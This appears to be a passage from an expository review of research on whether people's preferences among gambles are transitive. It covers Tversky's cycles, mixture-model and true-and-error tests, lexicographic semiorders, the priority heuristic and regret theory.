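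Suppose a person's true probabilities lie on a flat part of the surface. In about half of all experiments, chance will move the observed proportions inward, and the statistic will be zero. In the other half, chance will move them outward, and the statistic will follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct distribution is therefore an equal mixture of zero and this chi-square distribution, which halves the p-value of any positive statistic. For example, Tversky's Subject 5 violated a single triangle inequality, with a statistic of 0.71. The p-value is .40 under the ordinary chi-square distribution and .20 under the correct one.

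Near an edge or a corner of the region, where several inequalities meet, the distribution becomes a chi-bar-square, which is a weighted average of chi-squares with different degrees of freedom. The weights depend on the shape of the region around the best-fitting point, and Davis-Stober published a method for calculating them in 2009.

### Tversky's students again

Subject 1 chose a over c on 70% of trials, c over e on 60%, and a over e on 15%. Since .70 + .60 − .15 = 1.15, which is above the maximum of 1, these proportions violate the triangle inequality, as do those for five other triples. But the p-value is .34, so a person who had a transitive ranking on every trial could easily have made these choices.

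The violations are small. All 20 inequalities could have held if seven of the student's 200 choices had been different, one in each of seven pairs. The majority choices would still have run from a to b, c, d, e and back to a. So although the student chose e over a 17 times in 20, this cycle is very close to one that a mixture of rankings can produce.

The number of violated inequalities is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Subject 5 violated one and Subject 1 violated six, but the evidence against Subject 5 is slightly stronger. Regenwetter and colleagues compare this to tossing ten coins 20 times each. If every coin lands close to ten heads, none need be biased, but one coin that always lands heads is strong evidence of bias.

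Of Tversky's eight students, two satisfied all the inequalities. Of the other six, only Subject 3 violated the mixture model significantly (p = .01). Subject 6 just missed significance, with a p-value that rounds to .05. The one significant result may be a false positive, but if all eight people obeyed the model, two p-values of about .05 or lower would occur at most 6 percent of the time. The reanalysis removes most, but not quite all, of the evidence against the mixture model in Tversky's data.

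We know why the rankings change in Jim's adviser's case, but the students' rankings are harder to explain. Subject 1 usually chose a over c and nearly always chose e over a. By the overlap argument above, a mixture can produce this only if the student ranked e first, a second and c last among these three gambles about half the time. That ranking is strange because c lies between a and e in both payoff and chance of winning. Someone who ranks the gambles by payoff, chance of winning or expected value never puts c last, and neither does someone who values x dollars at x to some power and maximizes expected utility, whatever the power. If the student had only shifted among standards like these, they would have chosen a over e at least as often as a over c, but they chose a over e 3 times and a over c 14 times.

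The mixture model fits this student only because it allows any ranking, including some that nobody has given a reason for holding. The model could still be true, and the test can't reject it. But unlike an unrestricted mixture, a rule such as the lexicographic semiorder explains why the student made these choices.

### Group data

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets in which many people had each compared every pair once. Here the model mixes the rankings of different people, which may differ as in Condorcet's example. The proportions fell outside the model in 12 data sets, and the violation was significant in four, less than 4 percent of the 107.

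This is weaker evidence for transitivity than it looks. Suppose that in a group comparing three options, 30 percent of the people have the same cycle, and the rest are spread evenly over the six possible rankings. Each preference in the cycle would then have a choice probability of .65. The three add up to 1.95, which is below the limit of 2, so the group would fit the mixture model. With the rest spread evenly, up to a third of the people could have the cycle and the group would still fit. Regenwetter and colleagues also put little weight on these results, but for a different reason. Some of the studies let people change earlier answers or didn't separate related questions, so a person's choices may not have been independent.

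### A new experiment without screening

They then ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, who had answered an advertisement and whom nobody had screened. Each student compared five gambles from each of three sets:

- Cash I was Tversky's set in 2007 dollars, from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40.
- Cash II ran from a 28 percent chance of $31.43 to a 44 percent chance of $20.00. All five gambles had an expected value of $8.80, which made the choices harder.
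- The noncash set offered gift certificates, for example for about 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches. Each student ranked the prizes beforehand, and the more attractive prizes had lower chances of winning.

The students saw every pair 20 times. Each made 818 choices, including practice and distractor trials, and at the end played one of their chosen gambles for real. The experimenters rotated the three sets and the distractors so that several other choices always came between two appearances of the same pair. They did this to make the repeated choices independent of each other, as their test requires, although Birnbaum disputes the assumption of independence.

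| Gamble set | Students outside the model | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cash I | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Cash II | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Noncash | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The mixture model fitted the other 36 of the 54 data sets perfectly. The article's text gives this number as 23, but its table of individual results lists 36. The companion paper supports the table, because it reports 34 data sets that both the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity fitted perfectly, which would be impossible if the mixture model fitted only 23.

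Regenwetter and colleagues point out that two significant violations in 54 tests are fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. However, the 5 percent rate applies only to people whose true choice probabilities lie on the boundary of the region the model allows. People well inside it hardly ever produce a false alarm, so the expected number is lower. Both violations came from the same student, Respondent 16, and both had p-values below .01. If all 18 students obeyed the model, an experiment like this would produce two such results from a single student less than 1 percent of the time. Respondent 16 therefore probably did violate the model. This student might have had cyclic preferences or made mistakes of a kind the model doesn't allow for.

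The mixture model can account for majority cycles that seem to contradict transitivity, but the other 17 students produced few such cycles. In 44 of the experiment's 54 data sets, the student's majority choices formed a ranking. Three data sets significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity but not the mixture model. These three could be real cases of Condorcet's paradox within one person, but the companion paper treats them as compatible with chance, since three false alarms in 54 tests would not be surprising.

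Most of these students made transitive choices most of the time, even though the gambles were designed to produce cycles. The evidence for their transitivity therefore doesn't depend on a clever model. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists the experiment among several recent ones that failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. His screening of participants may partly explain the difference.

### How much a good fit tells us

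The test might have failed to reject the model because it was too weak. To check this, Regenwetter and colleagues picked 1,000 combinations of choice probabilities at random from outside the region the model allows and simulated one person for each, with 20 choices per pair. The test rejected the model for 76.6 percent of the simulated people.

This is an average over nearly all possible combinations of ten choice probabilities, including many that no theory predicts. The chance of detecting a cycle like the ones Tversky was looking for is a different quantity, and it depends heavily on how reliably the person chooses. Someone with a steady cycle over three options who errs on 20 percent of choices would follow each preference in the cycle 80 percent of the time. The three probabilities add up to 2.4, well above the limit of 2, and with 20 choices per pair, a test of that triple would detect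 the cycle roughly three times in four. If the same person erred on 30 percent of choices, the total would be 2.1, and the test would detect the cycle only about one time in seven.

The test does reject the model on some real data. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to Waite's 2001 data on gray jays, 4 of the 12 birds violated the model significantly. None of the five people in a 2006 study by Tsai and Böckenholt did, even though each made a very large number of choices.

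A perfect fit can also mean that a person has hardly any preferences. If someone tosses a coin on every trial, the true probabilities are all one half, well inside the allowed region. With 20 choices per pair, the observed proportions would satisfy all 20 inequalities more than nine times in ten. This is an advantage over weak stochastic transitivity, which a coin-tosser's observed majorities often appear to violate. But a perfect fit can't distinguish a person who moves among many rankings from one who has none.

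At least one student in the Illinois experiment looks like such a case. The researchers also looked for cyclic triples in each student's first answers to the ten pairs, then in the second answers, and so on, which gave 200 triples to check per gamble set. Someone choosing by coin toss would produce about 50 cycles. Respondent 13 had 49 in Cash II, and the mixture model fitted those choices perfectly. The gambles in that set all had the same expected value, so the student may not have cared which one to take.

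### When people can say they have no preference

Forced choice can turn a lack of preference into a cycle. Suppose a student has no preference between neighboring gambles in Tversky's set, but takes the larger payoff because the experimenter wants an answer. The student does prefer e to a. This student would always choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a. These choices form a cycle, even though the student's only strict preference among those five pairs is for e over a.

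Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommended moving away from forced choice. In *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (2012), Regenwetter and Davis-Stober let people say they had no preference. They tested a mixture of rankings that allow ties (strict weak orders). Five options have 541 such rankings, compared with 120 rankings without ties (linear orders).

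Allowing ties makes room for more rankings, but the model still imposes strong conditions. The triangle inequality holds as before, with P(x over y) now meaning the probability of a strict preference for x. There is also a condition in the other direction:

P(x over z) ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z).

If a ranking puts x above z, y must be below x, above z, or both. So whenever the person prefers x to z, she must also prefer x to y or y to z. With forced choices, this follows from the triangle inequality for the reverse order, but when people can decline to state a preference, it is a separate condition.

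In a ranking with ties, if each gamble is tied with the next, the first is tied with the last. The student described above would violate this rule by reporting no preference between neighboring gambles in the series a, b, c, d, e, but a clear preference for e over a. Similarly, a coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste the difference when enough grains are added.

Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that choices among gambles of the kind used to provoke intransitivity were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings. This counts against stable cycles and against the idea that people notice only large differences, which would make indifference intransitive even without a cycle. They concluded that researchers should stop developing new intransitive theories and work on explaining why preferences look like rankings.

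That advice is stronger than the result supports. Two models can fit the same data equally well, and Regenwetter and colleagues had acknowledged in 2011 that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also account for the choices they studied. They defended their model on grounds of parsimony, arguing that a model that allows so few patterns and still fits so many people should stand until someone finds a better one.

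### Comparing models person by person

Finding the best explanation of a person's choices requires testing both transitive and intransitive models on that person. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, developed a method for finding both the strategy that best describes a person and the best account of why that person's choices vary. The person may have a single strategy and make errors, for example, or may switch among several strategies. The method penalizes models flexible enough to fit almost any set of choices.

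A mixture model need not assume transitive preferences. A person could switch among several lexicographic semiorders instead of several rankings, ignoring small differences in the chance of winning on one trial and considering them on the next. In *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) compared mixtures of strict weak orders with mixtures of lexicographic semiorders. Comparing two mixtures is fairer than comparing a transitive mixture with one fixed cycle, because both theories then allow the person to vary. The study also let people say that they had no preference.

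Park, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Aging and Tests of Rationality*, used Bayesian model comparison to test whether older people are more likely to violate transitivity. They compared weak orders with lexicographic semiorders for each of 21 people aged 60 to 75 and 20 people aged 18 to 30. They found weak evidence that the older group violated transitivity more often, but a second analysis, which estimated the distribution of strategies in each group, suggested that the two groups were similar. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

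Even when a semiorder describes someone best, their preferences may be transitive, because many semiorders are, including those with a very small or very large threshold. The number of people who seem to follow semiorders is therefore an upper limit on the number whose cycles come from semiorders.

Whether a person's choices count as transitive also depends on which transitive model the researcher chooses. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, argued that studies had reached opposite conclusions because they modeled the variability of choices differently. They asked how each person's choices were transitive as well as whether they were. They found evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students. The chi-bar-square test showed only one significant violation, but it was a test of the mixture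 model, so the two results don't conflict.

The same problem arises in brain research that sorts people by whether their preferences are transitive. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher and colleagues used a numerical index to measure how intransitive each participant was, and looked for brain activity associated with intransitive preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected in a commentary that the index didn't come from any model of choice, and reclassified the participants by the mixture model and by weak stochastic transitivity. An index that counts cycles will give a high score to someone who is nearly indifferent, so brain activity associated with a high score might reflect indecision.

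People's choices can vary without their preferences being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) describes tests in which people with damage to part of the frontal lobe compared items in sets of five, choosing 15 times between each pair. Their preferences were unstable, but the triangle inequalities showed no sign of intransitivity.

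## Could tests on choice proportions miss real cycles?

The mixture test could miss real cycles because it uses only how often a person chose each option from each pair and ignores which choices she made together. Birnbaum (2011) illustrates this in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* with two hypothetical people who each make all three comparisons between A, B and C 100 times. He sorts their answers by the pattern they form in each repetition.

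| Pattern in one repetition | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

The first person's answers are always transitive and the second person's never are, but both choose A over B 66 times, B over C 66 or 67 times, and A over C 33 or 34 times. The sum in the triangle inequality is 1.00 for the first person and .98 for the second, so neither exceeds the limit of 1.

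A real person could behave like the second one, who switches between a cycle and its exact reverse, by using Tversky's semiorder and changing which attribute she looks at first. With his gambles, looking first at the chance of winning can produce the cycle he predicted, and looking first at the payoff can produce the reverse. Her proportions violate the triangle inequality only if she has one of the two cycles more than two thirds of the time.

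A cycle can also hide behind a ranking. Someone who has the cycle half the time and the ranking A, C, B the other half is exactly at the limit. (Birnbaum's table gives this example frequencies of 66 and 34, which would violate the inequality, but the proportions printed below them fit an even split.)

Birnbaum concludes that researchers should analyze whole response patterns. Nobody can do this for Tversky's students, because only their choice proportions survive.

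### Separating errors from preferences

Looking at patterns brings back the problem of noise, since a person with a firm ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by mistake. Birnbaum and Gutierrez handle this with a true-and-error model, in which a person's true preferences, transitive or not, stay fixed throughout a block of trials. The person reports each preference wrongly with some probability, called the error rate, which is below one half and can differ from one choice problem to another.

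To estimate the error rate, the researcher presents the same choice twice in a block. A person reverses her choice if she makes an error on one presentation and not on the other. Each of the two orders has probability e(1 − e), so

P(reversal) = 2e(1 − e).

This is the same whichever option she truly prefers. If 32 percent of people reverse their choice, e must be .2, because 2 × .2 × .8 = .32.

The researcher can then estimate the share p of people who truly prefer a to c. Those who choose a both times either prefer it and made no errors, or prefer c and made two:

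P(a both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

If the error rate is .2 and 34 percent of people choose a both times, then half of all people truly prefer a. If only 4 percent choose it both times, nobody truly prefers it, because two errors in a row would account for the whole 4 percent. Earlier versions of the model assumed that every problem had the same error rate or that everyone was transitive. Repeating the questions makes both assumptions unnecessary.

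For a triple, there are eight possible true patterns: six rankings and two cycles. Each can produce any observed pattern if the person makes the right errors. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the error rates for A against B, B against C, and A against C. The probability of observing A over B, B over C and C over A is

p(cycle)(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)

+ p(ABC)(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + p(CAB)(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₃) + p(BCA)e₁(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)

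+ p(ACB)(1 − e₁)e₂e₃ + p(BAC)e₁(1 − e₂)e₃ + p(CBA)e₁e₂(1 − e₃)

+ p(reverse cycle)e₁e₂e₃.

A person who truly has the cycle shows it if they make no errors. They show one of the rankings on the second line after one error, one of those on the third line after two, and the reverse cycle after three.

Repeating the questions makes real cycles much easier to recognize. If every error rate is 10 percent, someone with the ranking A, B, C will choose A over B, B over C and C over A 8 percent of the time, while someone who truly has that cycle will show it 73 percent of the time. If they answer all three questions twice, the ranked person shows the cycle both times less than 1 percent of the time, but the cyclic person still does so 53 percent of the time. Repetition also supplies enough data to estimate the model, which has ten unknowns for a triple, whereas a single round of answers gives only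 eight frequencies.

### Independent errors or independent choices

The mixture test and the true-and-error model both allow a person's preferences to change, but at different times. In the mixture test, she draws a new ranking for every choice, so her choices are independent and knowing one doesn't help us predict the next. In the true-and-error model, her true preferences last for the whole block and only her errors are independent. If she chose a over c earlier in the block, she will probably do so again. Choices are independent in this model only if her true preferences never change.

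The models also handle mistakes differently. Birnbaum notes that someone who lifts a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram one will judge the lighter coin heavier about 20 percent of the time, although nobody prefers less gold. The mixture model doesn't allow for errors, so choosing the lighter coin would have to reflect a true preference at that moment. Now suppose people choose between an even chance of $95 or $12 and an even chance of $84 or $10. If they reverse their choice 18 percent of the time when asked again, the error rate in a model that allows for errors is 10 percent, so about one choice in ten should favor the worse gamble even if everyone prefers the better one.

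Birnbaum shows with invented data that the two methods can reach opposite conclusions about transitivity. In 200 repetitions, a person chooses A over B 79.5 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent, and A over C 40.5 percent. The first two proportions minus the third equal .99, which is within the triangle inequality's limit of 1. But her most frequent pattern is a cycle, which occurs 71 times, and independent choices would produce it only about 55 times. A true-and-error model fits the data almost perfectly if she has the cycle 66 percent of the time and the ranking A, C, B otherwise. Birnbaum could find no acceptable fit without a true cycle.

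The model has a weakness that matters for Tversky's gambles, because it assumes that whatever a person chooses consistently is her true preference. If she misreads a choice the same way both times, the model counts her error as a true preference.

### Tversky's gambles with hundreds of people

Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied the model to choices among Tversky's five gambles by people they had not screened. In their first experiment, participants chose between gambles on a computer, which showed the chances of winning as numbers. Everyone compared all ten pairs twice, with the positions of the gambles switched the second time. One sample of 417 students saw Tversky's original payoffs, and another of 327 saw payoffs 100 times larger.

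In both samples, most people chose the gamble with the better chance of winning in each of the ten pairs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked for cycles in the triple a, c and e. With the original payoffs, five people twice showed the cycle Tversky predicted, and five twice showed its reverse. With the larger payoffs, one person twice showed the predicted cycle, and one twice showed the reverse.

The second experiment tested whether Tversky's discs, which showed the chance of winning but gave no numbers, had caused the cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez randomly assigned 321 new students to see pie charts either alone or with the percentages printed on them. They repeated this with 340 people from the internet, who were older and better educated than the students.

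| Sample | Chance of winning shown as | People | Estimated share truly intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, original payoffs | Numbers | 417 | 5% |
| Students, payoffs 100 times larger | Numbers | 327 | 1% |
| Students | Pies with numbers | 161 | 1.8% |
| Internet participants | Pies with numbers | 139 | 1.1% |
| Students | Pies only | 160 | 5.8% |
| Internet participants | Pies only | 201 | 5.8% |

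The estimate in the first row doesn't fit the idea that numbers remove the cycles, but it is the least reliable one. Only 3 of its 5 percentage points came from the predicted cycle, and the other 2 came from the reverse cycle. The model also didn't fit the first experiment's data well, partly because some people made far more errors than others. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez allowed for these differences in the sample with the original payoffs, the estimate fell to 3 percent.

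The results with pies alone are stronger evidence of real cycles. Across the 361 people in that condition, a model that allowed cycles fitted much better than one that didn't, and nearly all the estimated cycles ran in Tversky's direction. Repeated random errors are therefore a poor explanation for these results.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez think the cause was a perceptual illusion. People treat the chances as equal and take the larger payoff when two slices look the same size, but weigh chance against payoff when the slices clearly differ. Tversky's display may have made the illusion more likely. He centered each slice on a vertical line, so a 30-degree difference between two slices moved each edge by only 15 degrees. Birnbaum and Gutierrez lined up one edge of every slice, so the other edge moved by the full 30. Tversky also showed his gambles on separate cards, which may have been harder to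 compare than two charts side by side on a screen.

If this explanation is right, these people made cyclic choices but may not have had cyclic preferences about money and chances. They would have chosen a over b because they thought the chances were equal, and might have chosen differently if they had seen the percentages. People were randomly assigned to see the same pies with or without numbers, and adding the numbers lowered the estimate from about 6 percent to less than 2 percent, which supports this explanation. But the numbers could also have changed how people compared the gambles, for example by making small differences seem more important.

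The estimates cover only the triple a, c and e, in which neighboring gambles differ by 8 or 9 percentage points in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores differences of 5 points but notices differences of 8 would have a cycle elsewhere in the set but not in this triple. A broader count suggests that few people were missed this way. In the first experiment, 5 of the 417 people and 10 of the 327 took the larger payoff in all four neighboring pairs in the full set but chose e over a.

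Most people who answered consistently had a transitive ranking of the gambles. In the sample with the larger payoffs, 183 people reversed at most one of their ten choices, and a stable cycle would have been easiest to see in this group. Birnbaum reports that 141 of them (77 percent) ranked the gambles by the chance of winning, and 17 (9 percent) had exactly the opposite ranking.

### Did Regenwetter's students choose independently?

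Regenwetter and colleagues spaced out the repetitions of each pair to make the choices independent. Birnbaum objects that they never checked whether this worked. He compared each student's 20 rounds of choices with one another and counted how many answers agreed. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds further apart agreed less. If agreement were equally likely to rise or fall with distance, the probability of seeing this in 15 or more students would be .004. The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the session.

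Drift doesn't by itself make the mixture test classify a transitive person as intransitive. If a student's choices come from one mixture of rankings in the first hour and another in the second, her overall proportions still come from a mixture of rankings, so the triangle inequalities still hold. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, make a similar point: the inequalities don't require choices to be independent or their probabilities to stay constant. The statistical test does require both, because it treats the 20 answers to each question as separate draws with the same probability. Dependence can therefore make its p-values wrong. Dependence also means the patterns contain information about cycles that the proportions leave out.

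Cha and colleagues, who include Regenwetter, also dispute that the choices were dependent. They counted how often each student switched between consecutive presentations of the same pair. If a student chooses one gamble with a constant probability θ and her choices are independent, she should switch 38θ(1 − θ) times on average over 20 presentations. A student whose preference drifts should switch less often, because her similar answers are bunched. About 3 percent of 540 tests found a significant departure from independence, no more than chance would produce.

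This is good evidence against large, frequent changes, but the test is weak for any single pair. Suppose a student chooses a over b with probability .8 in the first ten presentations and .2 in the last ten. The test would detect even this change only about three times in ten. It could easily miss smaller changes spread over many pairs, which could still show up in Birnbaum's comparison because it combines all the pairs.

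In 2012 Birnbaum turned his comparison into a formal test and added another based on how much the agreement between rounds varied. Cha and colleagues simulated independent choices and found that the added test gave unreliable p-values, while their results for the original comparison were less clear. Their stronger objection is that Birnbaum had analyzed only one of the three gamble sets, and his results did not recur in the same students' choices from the other two. Since the students answered questions from all three sets in rotation, a general change in their attitude to risk should have affected their choices in every set. The evidence for drift in this experiment is therefore suggestive and may be specific to one set.

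Independence clearly fails when researchers pool different people's answers, as Regenwetter and colleagues did with many older data sets. In Birnbaum and Gutierrez's sample with the larger payoffs, 43 of the 327 people chose a over e both times. If the two answers were independent, we would expect about 13. Some people prefer a, so they choose it repeatedly. Birnbaum's model fits these data because each person in it has a lasting preference.

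### One student's repeated cycle

Birnbaum also found a student in Regenwetter's experiment, Participant 4, who may have had a real cycle. This student chose a over b 90 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent, and d over a 80 percent. The student made all four choices in 12 of the 20 rounds.

If choices are independent, a mixture of rankings could produce this cycle at most 31.6 percent of the time, and the probability that it would do so 12 or more times in 20 is only .008. But Birnbaum had not picked these four gambles in advance. The five gambles contain five possible sets of four, and there were 18 students to search, so he allows that the cycle may not be real.

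The patterns add little information beyond the proportions here. If this student had chosen independently each time with the same proportions, the cycle would be expected about 10 times in 20, close to the 12 observed. The four proportions already add up to 3.35, above the maximum of 3 for a mixture of rankings, but Regenwetter's test didn't find the violation significant. This student is therefore a borderline case by either method.

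Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo argued in a 2011 reply to Birnbaum that analyzing whole patterns would require much more data. Answers to the ten pairs can form 1,024 patterns, but each student completed only 20 rounds, so most patterns could not have appeared even once. Researchers can instead look at three or four gambles at a time, as Birnbaum did, but with many such subsets to check, they could find a cycle by chance.

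### Three linked sets of gambles

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, collected more data from each person. Their three experiments included 136 students, who compared five gambles from each of three sets. Each pair appeared twice in every block, and students in the first experiment completed up to 20 blocks over two sessions a week apart. Ten participants played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

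| Attributes that varied | First gamble | Last gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs | 50% chance of $84, otherwise $24 | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $8 |
| Chance and lower payoff | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $24 | 66% chance of $100, otherwise $8 |
| Chance and higher payoff | 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 66% chance of $84, otherwise nothing |

Within each set, payoffs changed in steps of $4 and chances in steps of 4 percentage points. Because the sets share these steps, a semiorder that explains a person's choices in one set also restricts her choices in the others. Suppose she looks first at the lower payoff and has a cycle in the first set because she ignores differences of $4 but not of $16. She should then ignore differences of $4 in the second set too.

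The experiments produced unexpectedly clear evidence that people's preferences change. In the first experiment, 10 of the 51 students gave opposite answers in two blocks to all 20 questions about a gamble set, and were perfectly consistent within each block. If their choices had been independent, with constant probabilities, the chance of any two blocks being exact opposites would have been at most about one in a million. One student ended the first session with a block in which all 60 answers followed one ranking per gamble set, then reversed all 60 in a block of the second session.

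These students had several transitive rankings, as in the mixture model, but they kept each ranking for a whole block or longer. The procedure may have encouraged this in the first two experiments, where the questions about each set came close together, so students could remember their answers and try to be consistent. The third experiment mixed the sets together, and only one of its 42 students had a complete reversal.

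Cycles remained rare in all three experiments. For each student and gamble set, Birnbaum and Bahra identified the most frequent pattern of choices in the four neighboring pairs and the extreme pair, separately for the two screen positions of the gambles. The two patterns agreed in 333 of the 408 cases, and only seven of these agreed patterns, from six students, were cyclic. Cyclic patterns also appeared in no more than 5 percent of the individual rounds of answers, so not many students can have had a cycle as an occasional second pattern.

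A few of the cycles might be real. In the set where the chance and the lower payoff varied, Participant 125 showed the same cycle 20 times out of 30, including both times in 7 of the 15 blocks. This result had a probability of .003 under a true-and-error model that allowed every transitive pattern but no cycles. But with 136 students and three gamble sets each, we would expect about one result this unlikely even if nobody had a real cycle.

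Even if this student's cycle is real, a semiorder can't explain it. The student ignored $4 differences in the lower payoff in that set but responded to them in the set where both payoffs varied. Only Participant 214 had cycles in two sets that a single semiorder could explain.

### Testing semiorders without looking for cycles

A person who uses a semiorder need not have any cycles, so finding few cycles doesn't show that people don't use semiorders. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, derived three other conditions that anyone using one must satisfy:

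- Priority dominance: if the most important attribute decides a choice, no change in the other attributes can reverse it.
- Integrative independence: if two changes are each too small to reverse a choice, making both together can't reverse it either.
- Interactive independence: if two gambles have the same value on an attribute, changing that value equally in both can't reverse the choice.

If people use one attribute at a time, their choices should satisfy three conditions, including priority dominance. In four studies, Birnbaum found that people systematically violated priority dominance and that most also violated the other two conditions. Very few individuals behaved as any semiorder requires.

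Birnbaum and Gutierrez had already tested interactive independence with two choices. In one, the safer gamble offered a 5 percent chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25, and the riskier gamble offered a 5 percent chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. In the other, the payoffs were the same, but both gambles had a 95 percent chance of the higher payoff. A person using a semiorder finds the chances equal within each choice and ignores them, so she should choose the same way both times. Allowing for errors, they estimated that 95 percent of people preferred the safer gamble when the chance of the higher payoff was 5 percent, but only 7 percent did when it was 95 percent.

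This makes sense if people multiply or otherwise combine payoffs with their chances. With a 5 percent chance of the higher payoff, a person will probably receive the lower one, so she cares more about whether it is $3.25 or $1.25. With a 95 percent chance, the difference between the higher payoffs, $7.25 and $4.25, matters more.

The result also counts against Tversky's additive difference model when people treat payoffs and chances as separate attributes. In that model, if two options have equal chances, those chances add nothing to the comparison, however high or low they are. The result doesn't rule out every theory that allows cycles. In regret theory, for example, the probability of an event affects how much the difference in payoffs matters.

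Some people might still use a semiorder for Tversky's gambles and another method for these. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore looked at the 37 students who seemed intransitive by Tversky's screening criterion. In both repetitions of the test, 26 of them made the same reversal as the majority. But by the model's estimate, only about 4 percent of the 321 students (13 people) were truly intransitive, so most of the 37 probably had no real cycle.

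Participant 214 in Birnbaum and Bahra's study is a better case. This student's two cycles fitted a single semiorder, but 43 of the student's 44 tests of interactive independence showed violations in the expected direction. A semiorder can't explain both results. Another possible explanation is that people treat similar values as equal before combining payoffs and chances, much as Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggested for the pies.

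### What this means for the priority heuristic

The priority heuristic of Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig is a semiorder with fixed thresholds, so these tests apply to it directly. For gambles with two possible payoffs, a person using it proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the lower payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff in either gamble, rounded to a convenient number such as 5, 10 or 20, choose the gamble with the higher one.
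2. Otherwise, compare the chances. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the better chance of the higher payoff.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger higher payoff.

The lower payoff is zero in all of Tversky's gambles, so the heuristic next compares the chances of winning. These differ by less than 10 percentage points for gambles one or two steps apart, so it selects the gamble with the larger payoff. They differ by more for gambles three or four steps apart, so it selects the gamble with the better chance. Most people should therefore choose a over c and c over e, but e over a.

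Instead, the majority in every group that Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested chose the gamble with the better chance of winning in all ten pairs, so the heuristic was wrong about seven of them. Its proponents had said that it may fail when one gamble's expected value is more than twice the other's, but the expected values of Tversky's gambles differ by at most about 25 percent. In Birnbaum and Bahra's three sets, the heuristic predicted only 9 of 30 majority choices correctly, fewer than expected from coin tosses. None of the 136 students followed its predicted pattern.

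The heuristic's supporters had defended it as a description of what most people choose. It fails by that standard, and the individual data don't support it either.

### Where the two camps agree

Birnbaum disagrees with Regenwetter's group about how to test transitivity, but both find few cycles with gambles like Tversky's. So their disagreement about independence has little effect on the overall result, although it matters for deciding whether particular people are exceptions.

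*Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018), a thesis that Regenwetter supervised, compared 26 models on Tversky's data, Regenwetter's two cash sets and a further experiment with two sessions. Significance tests gave little evidence against transitivity. But mixtures of semiorders also fitted the choices fairly well, and Bayesian comparisons favored different models for different people and gamble sets. These results don't conflict with Birnbaum's rejection of semiorders, because many rules predict similar choices among these gambles, while his separate tests used gambles for which semiorders and other rules predict different choices.

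Researchers who think some cycles are real also take the true-and-error model seriously. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to a later paper by Birnbaum, calls the model a logically coherent alternative but notes that not everyone considers it uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

Birnbaum himself suspects that some of Tversky's students did have cycles, though he thinks people have exaggerated their importance. He and Bahra caution that researchers have tested only a tiny fraction of possible choice problems. Someone who ranks all the tested gambles consistently could still have a cycle among others.

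## Does regret lead people to choose in cycles?

In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, the other classic source of evidence for cycles, and David Bell published a similar theory. Loomes and Sugden assumed that people choosing between two gambles think about how they will feel if the one they reject pays more. The theory therefore compares the two gambles' payoffs in each state of the world, meaning each way chance could turn out.

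### How regret produces a cycle

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, write the rule as follows. A person chooses x over y when

p₁·Q[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + … + pₙ·Q[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)] > 0.

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, and u(x₁) is the utility of what x pays in that state. The function Q turns each difference in utility into an advantage or a disadvantage. It is increasing, and Q(−d) = −Q(d), so a shortfall in utility counts as much as a lead of the same size. If Q is linear, the rule is the same as expected utility. Regret theory produces cycles because it also assumes regret aversion, which means that large differences in utility count disproportionately more than small ones.

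Suppose there are three equally likely states, and utility equals the payoff.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Let Q(d) be d² when d is a lead and −d² when it is a shortfall. A leads B by 2 in the first state and trails by 1 in the other two. Leaving out the common factor of one third, the comparison gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the person chooses A over B. In the same way, she chooses B over C and C over A.

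All three gambles offer payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, each with a one-in-three chance, so she would be indifferent between them under expected utility or prospect theory. Her cycle comes entirely from how the payoffs line up across states. The states correspond to attributes in Tversky's additive difference model, so his theorem implies that with three or more states, preferences among some gambles will cycle unless Q is linear.

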